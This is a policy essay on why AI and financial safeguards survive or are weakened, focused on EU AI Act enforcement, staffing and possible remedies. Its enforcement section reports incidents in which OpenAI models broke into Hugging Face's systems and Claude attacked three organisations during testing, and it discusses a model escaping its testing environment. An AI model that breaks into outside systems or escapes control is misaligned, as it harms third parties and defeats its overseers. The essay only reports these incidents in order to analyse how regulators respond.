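
A recent, visible harm helps safeguards survive. Such harms led to the nudifier ban within months and to stricter bank capital rules after 2008. But regulators' 2023 plan to raise capital requirements became a plan to lower them, despite the recent and visible collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, and the core of REACH survived without a comparable disaster.

Legislators may also find it easier to resist companies that disagree with each other. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 while other developers opposed it, and copyright holders had an interest in the training-data summaries that AI developers tried to avoid. But Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 even though Musk supported it and Anthropic cautiously backed it.

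Leading companies have less reason to fight a law that requires what they already do. This probably helped SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework survive. It does not explain why the EU's training summaries survived, because developers disclosed very little about copyrighted data in 2023. If this pattern holds generally, the safeguards most likely to survive are those that change the least. They can still be useful if they stop companies from abandoning a good practice when competition gets tougher.

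A rule that binds few firms should have few opponents, but this does not help much when they are among the richest companies in the world. New York's ban on releasing dangerous models would have bound only a handful of developers, and it did not survive. The capital surcharge for the eight largest American banks has survived, but so has REACH registration, which binds thousands of companies.

The weakest explanation is that a safeguard lasts longer if a regulator can adjust it without new legislation. This power protects a safeguard only while the officials who hold it want to keep the rule strict. The Commission can adjust the EU's compute threshold and appears to have left the threshold unchanged despite pressure to raise it, but American regulators used similar powers to relax the rules for swap dealers and medium-sized banks.

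Two other patterns fit the table somewhat better. Duties to publish or register information mostly survived, while duties that could keep a product off the market or let outsiders check it often did not. REACH is the main exception, because it bars companies from selling chemicals they have not registered.

Safeguards also did better when an organised group stood to lose from their removal. National authorities wanted the database of exempted systems, and state attorneys general wanted to keep their powers. But consumer organisations wanted the AI Liability Directive and could not save it, so it probably helps if the group has formal powers.

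### Enforcement so far

Safeguards are easier to enforce when a company must meet them before it can legally sell its product, as under REACH and type approval. Developers of general-purpose AI models need no approval before release, so the AI Act's rules for these models depend much more on what the Commission does afterwards.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers. It can fine a developer just for refusing to answer a request for information, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

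The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

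The first serious test concerns that summer's security incidents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Parliament's negotiator Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

The AI Office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In a second round, the Office asked how many incidents there had been, how many had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. Both companies had replied by late November, but the Commission refused to publish the number of incidents, as 黃 (2026)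 reports in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家*.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had not found either company in breach or fined them, and it does not appear to have fined any other model developer. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites Bloomberg.

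What happens next may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. 黃 quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who says this clearly excludes testing from the Act. An unnamed Commission official argues that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, since Hugging Face has customers there.

The exemption sensibly lets researchers test a dangerous model without first completing paperwork meant for finished products. But on Scannell's reading, a developer could avoid the Act's duties even if its unreleased model attacked a real company. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this phrase refers to deliberate tests outside the laboratory, so it does not easily cover a model that escapes by accident. The Commission may have a better case if it treats the incidents as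 evidence of poor risk assessment, particularly if any of the models were already on the market.

Staffing is another limit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), though other reports give 38 or about 40. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030 (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). A unit this small will probably have to respond to complaints and scandals, and will have little time for routine inspections.

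The AI Office also has to rely heavily on what developers report. An open letter that Uuk describes asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office would have trouble proving that a developer had understated its training compute to stay below the threshold.

National enforcement is further behind. Member states had until August 2025 to notify the Commission of their single contact point for supervision, but only eight had done so by March 2026, 高 reports. National authorities will have to supervise most high-risk systems from December 2027. The omnibus moved some work to the AI Office, including supervision of certain systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to White & Case. The AI Office is therefore likely to enforce the nudifier ban against Grok.

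### Which remedies might work?

Publishing meeting records is the easiest remedy. Researchers can use them to calculate industry's share of meetings, but the counts for the AI Act and the Volcker rule do not show that disclosure changed any decision. Written reasons for changes, like those in the Commission's 2003 memorandum on REACH, would be more useful. EU negotiators could publish a similar document after each trilogue. They could also invite comments on any major provision that did not appear in any of their drafts, such as the new power to limit overlapping duties.

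Review clauses have a poor record when nothing happens if the regulator fails to act. The European Commission, for example, has had 20 years to choose which polymers need registration and still has not done so. A change that takes effect automatically is a stronger safeguard, but regulators can cancel it, as they did with the planned reduction of the swap-dealer threshold. A fixed date also gives companies and governments something to bargain with, as the August 2026 deadline did in the talks on machinery. Even so, the machinery rules would be safer with a clause that applied the AI Act directly again if the Commission missed its 2028 deadline.

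A second, qualitative test can catch cases that a numerical threshold misses, but only if the regulator uses it. The Commission has postponed work on the criteria for designating AI models below the compute threshold, and the Fed made little use of its discretion over medium-sized banks.

Under REACH, companies must supply toxicity data for small volumes of an older substance only if there is reason to suspect it is harmful, and there may be no such reason because nobody has tested it. For AI, it would help to base the second test on facts that developers already have to report. A serious incident, for example, could automatically trigger a review of whether a smaller model needs the stricter duties.

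Public funding could help groups that cannot afford to take part in technical work. The EU already funds consumer, environmental and workers' organisations in European standardisation, but companies and consultancies still supplied more than half of the AI committee's members in early 2025. Uuk reports that the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views in November 2026. This gives public-interest groups a formal voice but does not pay for their experts.

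Form letters gave officials little help with the Volcker rule, so funding a few specialists would probably do more than funding a larger campaign. The money should come from a body that does not write the rules, because a group that depends on the Commission for its budget may hesitate to criticise it.
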